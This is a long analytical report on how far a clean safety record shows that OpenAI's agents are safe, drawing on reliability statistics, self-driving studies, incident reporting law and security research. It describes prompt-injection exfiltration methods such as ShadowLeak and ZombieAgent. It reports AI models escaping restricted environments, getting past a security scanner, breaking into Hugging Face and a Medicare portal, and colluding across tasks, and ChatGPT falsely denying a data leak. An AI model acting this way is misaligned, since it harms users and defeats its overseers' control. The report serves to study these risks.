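The rule of three gives an upper bound, but it doesn't show how much a record without harm should change someone's mind. Suppose a customer thinks an agent is equally likely to be unsafe, falling for 10% of attacks, or safe, falling for 1%. If there were 100 attacks and 10% of the resulting harms were detected, the unsafe agent would produce one detected harm on average, and the safe one 0.1.

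If harms occur independently and the expected number of detected harms is *m*, the chance of detecting none is exp(−*m*). That is 37% for the unsafe agent and 90% for the safe one. Both would probably, or at least quite possibly, have a clean record. Bayes' theorem gives the customer's new probability that the agent is safe:

0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 0.368) ≈ 71%

So a million sessions without a detected harm move the customer from 50% to 71%. A more sceptical customer who started at 20% would reach only 38%.

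The same record is much stronger evidence against a terrible agent. An agent that fell for half of all attacks would have produced five detected harms on average and had only a 0.7% chance of a clean record. If that had been the unsafe possibility, the clean record would have raised the customer's confidence that the agent was safe from 50% to about 99%. Better detection has a similar effect. If people noticed half of all successful attacks, an agent that fell for 10% of attacks would also have produced five detected harms on average and the safe one 0.5, so a clean record would again have raised the customer's confidence to about 99%.

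More generally, if an unsafe agent would be expected to produce *U* detected harms and a safe one *S*, a record with no detected harm multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by exp(*U* − *S*). Raising the probability of safety from 50% to 95% requires a difference of about 3, the same number as in the rule of three.

A clean record is evidence that an agent is safe if an unsafe agent would have caused harm that somebody detected. The evidence is strong when an unsafe agent would be expected to cause three or more detected harms and a safe agent almost none. If neither would have caused any detected harm, a clean record should not change what people believe about the agent's safety.

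### Aircraft software

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined this problem in software for jobs such as flying airliners. A common requirement for aircraft systems was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

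"Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who knows only that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. On this analysis, the chance that it runs for a further *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so the program has even odds of lasting as long again. For even odds of a billion more hours, the observer must first watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

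The formula implies that a clean record gives a company less assurance when use of its product is growing quickly. If we count sessions instead of hours, an agent with a million clean sessions has a 91% chance of getting through the next 100,000 without a detected harm, but only about a 9% chance of getting through the next ten million. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the formula starts by giving every failure rate equal weight, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is rather unrealistic.

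Starting with more knowledge helps less than one might hope. In another example, an observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. In one version, the observer must already put the chance at about 46% before the test, because a thousand hours without failure adds only about four percentage points.

The paper also covers a run of successful projects, much like a company's record of launching several agents without a disaster. If someone begins with no opinion and sees *n* successes out of *n*, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 6/7, or 86%, after five good launches. Littlewood and Strigini thought such figures were probably optimistic, because the calculation is valid only if the next project resembles the previous ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.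 They asked whether an automatic landing system resembles a fly-by-wire system, and one could ask the same about an agent that reads email and one that sends it.

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment rests more on finding and fixing faults than on the absence of observed harm. Littlewood and Strigini give data on finding and fixing faults from the testing of one command-and-control system. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had reached. By the 130th, that average had more than tripled, but total testing time was 70 times the new average. Common faults appear first, so the ones that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

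A fault that rare hardly matters in a program that nobody is attacking, but it might matter in an agent, because an attacker can search for the fault and then trigger it as often as they like. A weakness can therefore go unnoticed through years of ordinary use and then cause thousands of failures in the week after an attacker finds it.

Repairs can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini argued that high confidence in a fix requires running the system for a long time afterwards without a failure. A company that patches its agent every few weeks never runs any one version for that long.

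People later cited the paper as proof that nobody can ever claim a failure rate below about one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had set no such limit, since what one can claim depends on the system and the available evidence. They still held that some requirements were too demanding for anyone to demonstrate before use. In those cases, society could accept a lower standard, at least at first, but should treat this as a decision about acceptable risk and not overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

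### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because they also rely on machine learning and their makers release them in stages. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, calculates how far such cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of American drivers. The first row of its results uses the exact version of the rule of three.

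| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any such event to show that the cars are no worse | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show that the cars are 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

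Testing for deaths takes about 170 times as many miles as testing for crashes, because deaths are that much rarer. Similarly, a record long enough to show that an agent seldom buys the wrong groceries could be far too short to rule out that it occasionally empties someone's bank account. To show that a harm occurs in at most one in ten million sessions, a company that detects half of such harms would need 60 million sessions without detecting one.

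Car crashes are easy to undercount, even though they usually leave much more evidence than a leaked email does. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate of 382 crashes per 100 million miles, twice the reported number.

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report on self-driving cars, concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". It also warned that other methods might not establish whether the cars are safe before release, so it recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in. This gives some support to staged release, but not to the idea that a clean record is enough to justify each stage.

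Zhao and colleagues replied with a Bayesian method that combines test miles with other evidence. An assessor states only a few beliefs that they can justify, and the method assumes whatever else would be least favourable to the car. Suppose the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, perhaps because its safety system is simple and well checked. They then need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

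The figure is lower because the 90% assessor starts out with most of the confidence, so the miles only need to cut the remaining doubt roughly in half. Good design evidence can therefore make up for a short record, but only if it is about the harm in question and somebody can check it.

### When the agent changes

All of these calculations assume that the system being observed doesn't change. *Certified Control* (2021) objects that a mileage record becomes invalid as soon as the developers change the code. If that were strictly true, an agent would almost never have a valid record, since OpenAI changes its models and safeguards every few months.

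Zhao and colleagues offer a more useful answer, because they calculate how much an old record still counts after the system or its surroundings change. The table covers a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, when the company wants to release a new version or send the old one to a different city. It shows how many more miles without a death the assessor needs to be 95% confident that the car is as safe as a human driver.

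| Confidence that the car will be no less safe after the change | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The new version needs more testing than the old one did if the chance that it is no worse is only 80%. The old version started with stronger support, in the form of strong evidence that it met its design goal. Under these cautious assumptions, an assessor with independent evidence about the new version might do better to judge it afresh.

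OpenAI's confidence that a new version is no less safe than the old one has to come from something other than the old version's record, such as tests of both versions. Anyone who compared the scores of ChatGPT agent and the o3 Operator, for instance, would have found it hard to be 99% sure that ChatGPT agent was no less safe.

Giving an agent a new permission changes its task more than moving a self-driving car to a new city does. The roads in the new city might be busier, but the car's task is still to drive without hitting anyone. An agent that has only read email has had no chance to cause harm by sending it. A million sessions of reading email may be good evidence of how often hidden instructions fool the agent, but not of how often users catch a bad draft.

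Unlike self-driving cars, agents also face attackers who respond to their success. A junction doesn't become more dangerous because many self-driving cars have passed through it safely, but criminals have more reason to attack an agent once millions of people have connected it to their email and bank accounts. The share of sessions that are attacked and the skill of the attackers can then both rise, even if OpenAI changes nothing. A first year without observed harm may mean only that attacking the agent wasn't yet profitable.

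### Getting used to it

A clean record can also affect the people who judge it. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, NASA officials knew of a problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts how they repeatedly approved flights anyway. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, and all seven crew members died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision, used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process in which people depart from a rule or standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes the normal way of working.

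Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, criticized NASA's reasoning in an appendix to the commission's report. Hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights, and officials had treated each safe return as a reason to accept the erosion next time. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from having survived the first shot in Russian roulette. The eroded seals were near misses that should have made people less confident, but anyone counting only accidents would have recorded those flights as successes.

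Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The flight record couldn't have settled that disagreement. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight, and even if the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights before that was 79%.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on Embrace The Red. He uses the term for a gradual and systemic over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents, even though the models are unreliable. Willison (2025) connected the essay to his own worry that no headline-grabbing prompt injection had yet caused real economic harm, and he wondered whether anyone would care about the problem until one did.

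Some of OpenAI's decisions fit this description. It released ChatGPT agent after the score for resisting data theft had fallen, and it released Work on a model it knew sometimes took serious actions without permission. But OpenAI probably had not stopped noticing warnings, since it published both findings and paused a model its own staff were using when the model misbehaved.

The comparison with NASA is also imperfect because NASA's engineers had designed the seals not to erode, so any erosion visibly departed from the standard. Without a published minimum score for prompt injection, OpenAI's standard could slip considerably and outsiders couldn't identify when it happened.

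Users may be more prone than OpenAI to widen an agent's permissions because they have seen no harm. Someone who has approved 200 harmless drafts is unlikely to read the 201st with much care, and each week without a problem makes it more tempting to turn approvals off. Less review would make the agent more dangerous even if the model stayed the same. Users would also be less likely to notice any harm, which would help keep the record clean.

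### When a track record is good evidence

Engineers rely on track records for bridges and lifts, and it would be odd to rule them out for agents. Zhao and colleagues note that established safety standards for industrial and railway systems allow "proven in use" arguments. Littlewood and Strigini also accepted that non-software products can become extremely reliable through a series of small improvements, if each one stays in use long enough to build a convincing record. Software in American telephone switches earned this kind of trust too, reportedly keeping downtime within three minutes a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990.

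A developer also can't start with a long record. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty is too great to justify large-scale use. It proposes relying on a combination of testing, careful engineering, feedback after release and a good safety culture. OpenAI would face the same problem if it had to prove through use that an agent was safe before releasing it.

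Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give the best technical defence of widening use in steps. They ask how much longer a system can run before the chance of an accident rises above an agreed level. Each safe period extends that time, and the operator can then expand use a little. They call this approach "substantially sound" in the right circumstances, and it needs far less evidence than showing that accidents will be rare over the system's whole lifetime.

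The method limits how fast a company can grow, because a larger fleet uses up the permitted distance sooner. Operators also need reasonable confidence in the system before they start. Bishop and colleagues expect the approach to be easiest for something like a factory crane, which does a limited job in a protected place, and hardest for cars that millions of consumers drive on unpredictable public roads. An agent that works on the open web and gets a new model every few months looks much more like the cars.

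In his *SCSC Talk* (2022), the safety engineer Philip Koopman argued that using early mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes the public to undue risk, and that phased releases of updates have the same problem. He proposed building up the safety case step by step instead of the mileage. Bishop and colleagues also require a reason to trust the system at the start, and Koopman differs from them mainly in giving a clean record less weight after that. His caution seems better suited to a product that faces attackers.

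A track record would be good evidence for granting some permissions, such as reordering groceries. Each order gives the agent a chance to buy the wrong thing, and most customers would notice if it did. If customers report 90% of such mistakes, 10,000 orders without a complaint put the error rate below about 0.03%. Few criminals would profit from causing these mistakes, so last year's rate is also a fair guide to next year's, provided the model hasn't changed much. OpenAI could reasonably cite a record like that for letting an agent reorder the weekly shop without asking, but would learn almost nothing from it about whether the agent should have access to the customer's email.

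## Would harm to users have come to light?

If criminals had stolen from users of OpenAI's agents on a large scale, the public would probably know by now. A few dozen thefts could easily have escaped public notice, because the victims might have seen nothing unusual and OpenAI had few legal duties to report what it found. The problems made public have mostly been flaws that outside researchers demonstrated.

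### What OpenAI has said about real attacks

In the week Atlas launched, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an "emerging risk" (quoted in Willison, 2025). About two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) that "we have not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers", though it expected them to put a lot of time and money into it. That statement could be true even if OpenAI had seen some attacks, and OpenAI didn't explain how many would count as significant.

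In its December post about Atlas, OpenAI wrote that it was discovering new attack strategies "before they show up in the wild". It was describing strategies that its own automated attacker had found, not claiming that nobody had attacked real users. In the same post, OpenAI said that it could copy outsiders' methods to improve its defences and that it looked for active attacks across its products, but it didn't say whether it had found any.

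In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI said that most of the attacks it saw people develop against ChatGPT tried to make it pass secrets from a conversation to an outsider. The model refused in most of the cases OpenAI knew about. For the remaining "rare cases", OpenAI had built a safeguard called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the agent is about to send out something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either asks the user for approval or blocks the transmission. So some attacks did fool the model, but OpenAI didn't say how many, what share came from criminals rather than researchers, or whether Safe Url had stopped them all.

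In these posts and on its page for users about prompt injection, OpenAI neither claims that no user has come to harm nor cites a clean record as a reason to give agents more access. The page describes real-time monitoring but has no figures for attacks or harm. OpenAI may have made such claims elsewhere, but these are the most likely places to find them.

### Users and attacks

OpenAI has published little about how many people used its agents. It first released Operator to subscribers on its $200-a-month Pro plan and doesn't appear to have said how many of them tried it.

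The best figures are for ChatGPT agent, although they come from one unnamed person. According to The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*, four million paying subscribers a week used the agent around its launch, or about 11% of all paying users, but fewer than one million did a few months later. The source said that people didn't know what to do with a general-purpose agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that slowness, unreliability and security problems contributed to the decline.

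The consultancy IntuitionLabs gives only a projection for Atlas, of 25 to 100 million "potential users" in 2026, and OpenAI closed the browser that August. Estimates of how many Shopify merchants went live on Instant Checkout range from about one dozen to three dozen. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Work and its coding agent Codex together had 10 million weekly users, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). Codex alone had roughly 8 million by mid-July, so Work may have been a small part of the total. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the number for Work, though, because some people use both.

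OpenAI also doesn't appear to have published how many tasks its agents ran, how many of those involved a logged-in site or a connected account, or how many exposed the agent to an attack. An absence of observed harm is weaker evidence of safety if the agents were little used, because they would have encountered few attacks.

Outside researchers analysed 1.2 billion addresses on the public web and found prompt injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000 (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*). If a million people each had an agent open 50 typical pages a week, the agents would load about 500 pages with injections each week. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code, so agents that worked only from screenshots would see injections on perhaps 150 of those pages.

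Few of those 150 would be attempts at theft. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions meant to disrupt AI systems, improve a company's reputation, protect content from copying or detect bots. The 13 models they tested on such injections complied at most 8% of the time, and the highest rates were for smaller models reading plain text. At 8%, about 12 injections a week would succeed across the million users, and most of those would do little damage.

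Google reached a similar conclusion from an archive that captures two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases, had a model classify the results and checked them by hand. They found many pranks and attempts to promote a business, but only a few injections aimed at stealing data, most of which looked like experiments. Attackers didn't seem to be using the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. But the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

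Neither study covers email, where an attacker can choose the victim and deliver the injection directly. Google's search also missed injections with unusual wording and did not cover most social media. The studies are therefore good evidence that an agent browsing ordinary websites seldom met a serious attack, but weak evidence about an agent reading its user's inbox.

### One stolen email

Suppose the fake delivery notice works, and the agent forwards a password-reset email to a stranger. The stranger takes over the user's account at an online shop and orders a laptop. The theft becomes public if all of the following happen (the percentages are invented):

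1. The user notices the order (50%).
2. The user traces the theft to the agent (10%).
3. The user reports it to OpenAI (50%).
4. OpenAI investigates and confirms what happened (50%).
5. OpenAI discloses it (50%).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives a chance of about one in 160 that any one theft becomes public, so there would have to be about 480 such thefts before it was 95% likely that at least one had. A user could skip the last two steps by going to a journalist, which would raise the odds, but the user would still have to work out that the agent was involved.

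Tracing the theft to the agent is probably the hardest step. Most people who found a strange laptop order would suspect a reused password or a leak at the shop. The agent's own history might not help them. In 2025 the security company Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which searches the web and the user's connected accounts to write a report. A single email could make the agent send private data to an attacker. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* quotes Radware's chief technology officer as saying there was "no way for victims to know their data has been compromised".

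Radware sells protection for agents, so it benefits from alarming people, but others have reported similar findings. The security company Check Point found a flaw that let ChatGPT leak a patient's name and medical assessment during an ordinary conversation. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the data anywhere, it confidently said it had not. In a later Check Point demonstration, the only sign that ChatGPT had opened the victim's mailbox was a small "Talked to Gmail" notice, according to ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko*. A user who had connected Gmail so that ChatGPT could read it would have little reason to find that notice suspicious.

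A company with a security team is much better placed to notice harm from an agent than someone who uses one to tidy their inbox. When OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI is better placed than its users to detect an attack. Operator ran on OpenAI's servers, where staff could technically access everything the user entered, as Rehberger pointed out in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*. The Radware attack also ran entirely in OpenAI's cloud, so a customer's security software couldn't see the data leaving, but OpenAI could have logged the request. OpenAI monitors for injections against users and can also catch people who test attacks on its platform before using them.

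But a monitor detects only what it was designed to recognise. Check Point's attack sent data through the system that looks up website addresses, which still worked inside an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The model treated the environment as unable to send data out, so it gave no warning and didn't ask for approval. OpenAI could have recorded every conversation and still not known that data was leaving.

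OpenAI may detect an attack once and still fail to stop it the next time. Some of Rehberger's tests on Operator triggered the prompt-injection monitor. He waited a few days, expecting the monitor to have learned from them, but his retries often worked at first, partly because he had changed the attack. OpenAI had updated the monitor within a day when its own red-teamers discovered new attacks, and it may not have noticed that the alarms Rehberger triggered were part of a serious attempt.

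OpenAI can also look for victims after someone reports a flaw by searching its old records for the same kind of attack. For ShadowLeak, it could have looked for cases where Deep Research sent encoded text to an unfamiliar address shortly after reading an email. Neither Radware nor Check Point describes OpenAI doing this. OpenAI may have searched without telling them, and deleted records or privacy rules might have limited what it could find.

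A Radware spokesperson said that the company hadn't seen anyone use the ShadowLeak flaw in a real attack, but Radware couldn't search OpenAI's servers. The Hacker News (2026) also reported no evidence of malicious use of the flaw Check Point had found. Such statements would be much more reassuring if OpenAI had said which records it searched and how far back they went.

### Who had to report what

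A company that confirms a theft doesn't necessarily have to tell the public. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, review the laws that specifically require companies to report AI incidents:

| Law | Who reports | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, report serious incidents to the authorities | The authorities have no duty to publish the reports |
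| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | No required disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | No required disclosure |

As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required or even encouraged AI incident reports. Forwarding a password-reset email to a stranger is far from catastrophic. An agent that tidies an inbox is also unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, whose definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

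More general laws on data breaches may apply. The EU's data protection rules, for example, usually require a company to notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. But a breach the company doesn't notice would go unreported, and lawyers could argue over whether an email forwarded by a customer's own agent counts as a breach by OpenAI.

Voluntary arrangements have mainly helped to uncover flaws. OpenAI pays outside researchers who show a realistic way for an attack to expose users' data. This encourages people to prove that a theft is possible, but customers don't learn from it whether one has happened. But under a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that signed would have had to give the authorities a reconstruction of serious incidents and an analysis of their causes, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*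 (2025).

Public databases of AI incidents would miss some harm to users, because they contain only what someone has published or volunteered. They rely heavily on the news, so they tend to pick up sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss small, scattered ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, except Alphabet. These incidents involve all kinds of AI, not just agents, but there are enough of them to suggest that journalists watch OpenAI closely. A striking theft by one of its agents would quickly make the news if someone knew the agent was responsible.

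### Flaws that outsiders demonstrated

Researchers have repeatedly shown that they could steal data from users of OpenAI's agents. The table gives the dates for four of the flaws they used. The ZombieAgent dates come from Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* and TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

| Flaw | Reported to OpenAI | Repaired |
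|---|---|---|
| Operator copied private details into a hostile webpage (Rehberger) | About three weeks before his post of February 2025 | The attack stopped working about two weeks after the report |
| ShadowLeak: Deep Research leaked data from Gmail (Radware) | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 |
| ZombieAgent: a way round the ShadowLeak repair (Radware) | September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| ChatGPT leaked conversations through a hidden channel (Check Point) | Check Point gives no date | 20 February 2026 |

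Rehberger hid instructions in a public discussion on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When he asked Operator to look at the discussion, it followed the instructions to another site where he was logged in, copied his email address and typed it into a page he controlled. The page captured each character as Operator typed it, so it got the address without a form being submitted. Operator usually asked for confirmation before submitting a form, but hardly ever before typing, so the confirmations worked as OpenAI had designed them but didn't prevent the theft.

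Radware's *ShadowLeak* claims a 100% success rate for the attack in repeated tests, while OpenAI's March 2026 post reports 50% for an email with nearly the same wording, which it attributes to outside researchers. The two companies may have tested different versions, since Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report. Even at 50%, an attacker could expect to steal from half of the people whose agents read the email under the test conditions.

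OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix the flaw, and launched ChatGPT agent, with its own connectors, during that time. It didn't tell Radware about the fix, and acknowledged the flaw only on 3 September. The fix stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a web address. Radware got round this by giving ChatGPT a set of ready-made addresses, one for each character, and having it open them in an order that spelled out the stolen text. OpenAI took about three months to fix that too.

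In June 2026 the security company LayerX tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking login credentials, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. In July Zenity Labs showed that one click on a manipulated link could create a new agent in an employee's ChatGPT account. The agent checked for an attacker's orders every five minutes and used the employee's connected apps without asking for approval, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*.

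In September Check Point described a second flaw, which let an attacker in one ChatGPT account get Gmail data from another. OpenAI has since shut down the internal service that made this possible, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

None of these accounts identifies a customer who lost anything. The OECD's incident monitor (2025) rightly recorded ShadowLeak as a flaw that could have led to harm. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent was also a demonstration. As of November 2026, there seems to be no confirmed public case of an outsider using prompt injection to steal from a user of Operator, ChatGPT agent, Atlas or Work.

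Demonstrations of flaws and actual harms usually reach the public in different ways. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures and flaws in AI agents from many companies. Real harm was involved in only 2 of the 199 records that came from researchers or companies disclosing a flaw responsibly, compared with 92 of the 110 records of attacks or attempted attacks in the wild. Rehberger's blog supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis, more than any other source, and none of them involved real harm.

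Kumar and colleagues warn that these shares reflect how people discover and publish incidents, and aren't failure rates. Still, some harm from agents becomes public. The registry includes 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A missing database is easier to notice and investigate than a copied email, because the email's owner still has the original.

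### Why the record might look clean

The explanation most favourable to OpenAI is that its safeguards worked, and the researchers' accounts give it some support. Radware's first attempts failed because the agent recognised the requests as malicious. Its researchers needed several rounds of work to find a version that succeeded reliably, and seeing parts of the agent's reasoning helped them. Rehberger's attempts to make Operator click "Update" buttons nearly always triggered a confirmation request. The safeguards would probably also have stopped casual attackers, including those behind the crude injections that Google found on the web.

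Skilled researchers, however, succeeded against one product after another. If criminals had made the same effort, some would very likely have succeeded too. The safeguards can explain why simple attacks failed, but not why nobody seems to have used the better ones. Google's results and OpenAI's own statement of November 2025 suggest that few serious attackers were trying. Thieves could already steal passwords with ordinary phishing emails, and in 2025 they had little reason to learn a new method for a product that most ChatGPT users had never opened.

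Poor detection could have hidden some thefts, but probably not thousands. Even at the pessimistic estimate that one theft in 160 becomes public, 10,000 separate thefts would produce about 60 public cases, and victims of the same campaign would be easier to connect. The evidence best fits few serious attacks, safeguards that stopped most crude attacks, and perhaps a small number of thefts that nobody traced. It doesn't fit well with many skilled attacks that the safeguards defeated, because OpenAI would have had good reason to publish the numbers.

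Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. The range for thefts from users of OpenAI's agents is probably that wide, because zero and several hundred are both possible.

OpenAI could narrow the range considerably, because the explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Serious attacks per million sessions | Success rate of new test attacks | Thefts found by searching old records |
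|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards worked | Many | Low | Few or none |
| Few serious attackers tried | Few | Could be high | Few or none |
| Thefts went unnoticed | Enough for some to succeed | High enough for some to succeed | Some |

If low use were the main reason, serious attacks might occur at an ordinary rate per session, but the total would be small. Harms should then begin to appear as more people use Work, even if attackers don't become more skilled.

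The detection probability is the hardest number to obtain, but OpenAI could estimate it with a test like the fake phishing emails companies send their own staff. It could recruit volunteers and put harmless injections in their inboxes that, if successful, make the agent forward a dummy message to an address OpenAI controls. If 100 of these attacks succeeded and five volunteers reported something odd, users would be detecting about 5% of such thefts. That estimate would probably still be too high, since volunteers for a security test are likely to watch their agent more closely than usual.

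## Did OpenAI learn of the dangers before the stakes rose?

Customers usually had access to an OpenAI consumer agent before anyone found its most serious weaknesses, although there is no public evidence that criminals found them first. OpenAI's record with unreleased systems in 2026 is mixed. In one case it caught a model misbehaving while a few staff were using it, withdrew access and added safeguards, which is how iterative deployment should work. In other cases its agents got into outside organisations' computers, and OpenAI found out days or months later.

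How much an incident reveals about consumer permissions depends on the kind of system involved. Customers' agents run with confirmations, monitors and other safeguards. In an internal deployment, OpenAI's own staff use a model for their work. A model in training or testing may have far fewer safeguards, either because it hasn't finished its safety training or because OpenAI has switched some of them off to measure what it can do. If a model like that breaks into a website, we learn that it can do it, but not how often a customer's agent would.

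### The dates

| Lesson | Kind of system | When the agent got the access | Who found the problem, and when | Repair or containment | Had customers' access already widened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker could take over a ChatGPT agent session | Consumer product | July 2025 | CAISI, in July 2025, after release | Within one business day of the report | Yes |
| New prompt injections fooled the Atlas agent | Consumer product | October 2025 | OpenAI's automated attacker, by December 2025 | By 22 December 2025 | Yes |
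| Stolen data could leave through browsing and connected apps | Consumer product | During 2025 | Radware reported one such attack in June 2025 | Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, in February 2026 | Yes |
| A long-running model got round its limits to finish a task | Internal deployment | First half of 2026 | OpenAI, during limited use by staff | OpenAI paused access, then restored it some weeks before 20 July 2026 | No, only some staff had this model |
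| An agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | Training or testing | 18 June 2026, without permission | OpenAI, by 12 August, in a review of old runs | OpenAI told the agency on 10 September | Work launched after the breach and before OpenAI had logged it |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | Testing | 8 July 2026 for the internet, without permission | OpenAI staff saw early signs in late May; Hugging Face caught the intrusion in July | OpenAI shut down the models between 20 and 29 July | Work launched two days before the breach |
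| A research model got onto the internet | Training | September 2026, without permission | OpenAI, in September | Training resumed on 1 October after repairs | Yes |

Among the consumer products, ChatGPT agent had the shortest delay, since CAISI found an attack on it in the month of release. CAISI had access before release, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), so it might have found the attack sooner. With Lockdown Mode, OpenAI already knew about the danger. It had tested ChatGPT agent for data theft before launch, but customers waited seven months for the setting.

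### A post to GitHub

The model OpenAI deployed internally was built to work on one problem for a very long time. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave it a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. But the contest rules asked for entries on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted its entry publicly. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions blocked them.

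OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The harm was slight, and the other contestants probably welcomed the idea. But if the model had published a customer's files, deleting the post would also have been too late to keep them private.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to get at other systems' private answers. The model found a way past the scanner and said that it was doing so, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time wasn't enough, because each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence had a result nobody would have approved.

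OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. It then reran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it hadn't timed out.

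This is the best example of iterative deployment in OpenAI's history with agents. Someone noticed the problem while few people had access, and OpenAI added safeguards before giving anyone else the model. There is less evidence that the safeguards work, since OpenAI didn't report how often they catch failures and tested them on failures it already knew about.

OpenAI published its account on 20 July and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The statement may well have been true of the deployment it described, but it covered only one group of users and one set of monitors, and the agents involved in the break-in were running elsewhere in the company.

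### Six weeks of warnings

In July, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has 898 tasks and measures whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. During the incident, the agents discussed tasks with each other, although they were not supposed to be in contact at all, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks they discussed.

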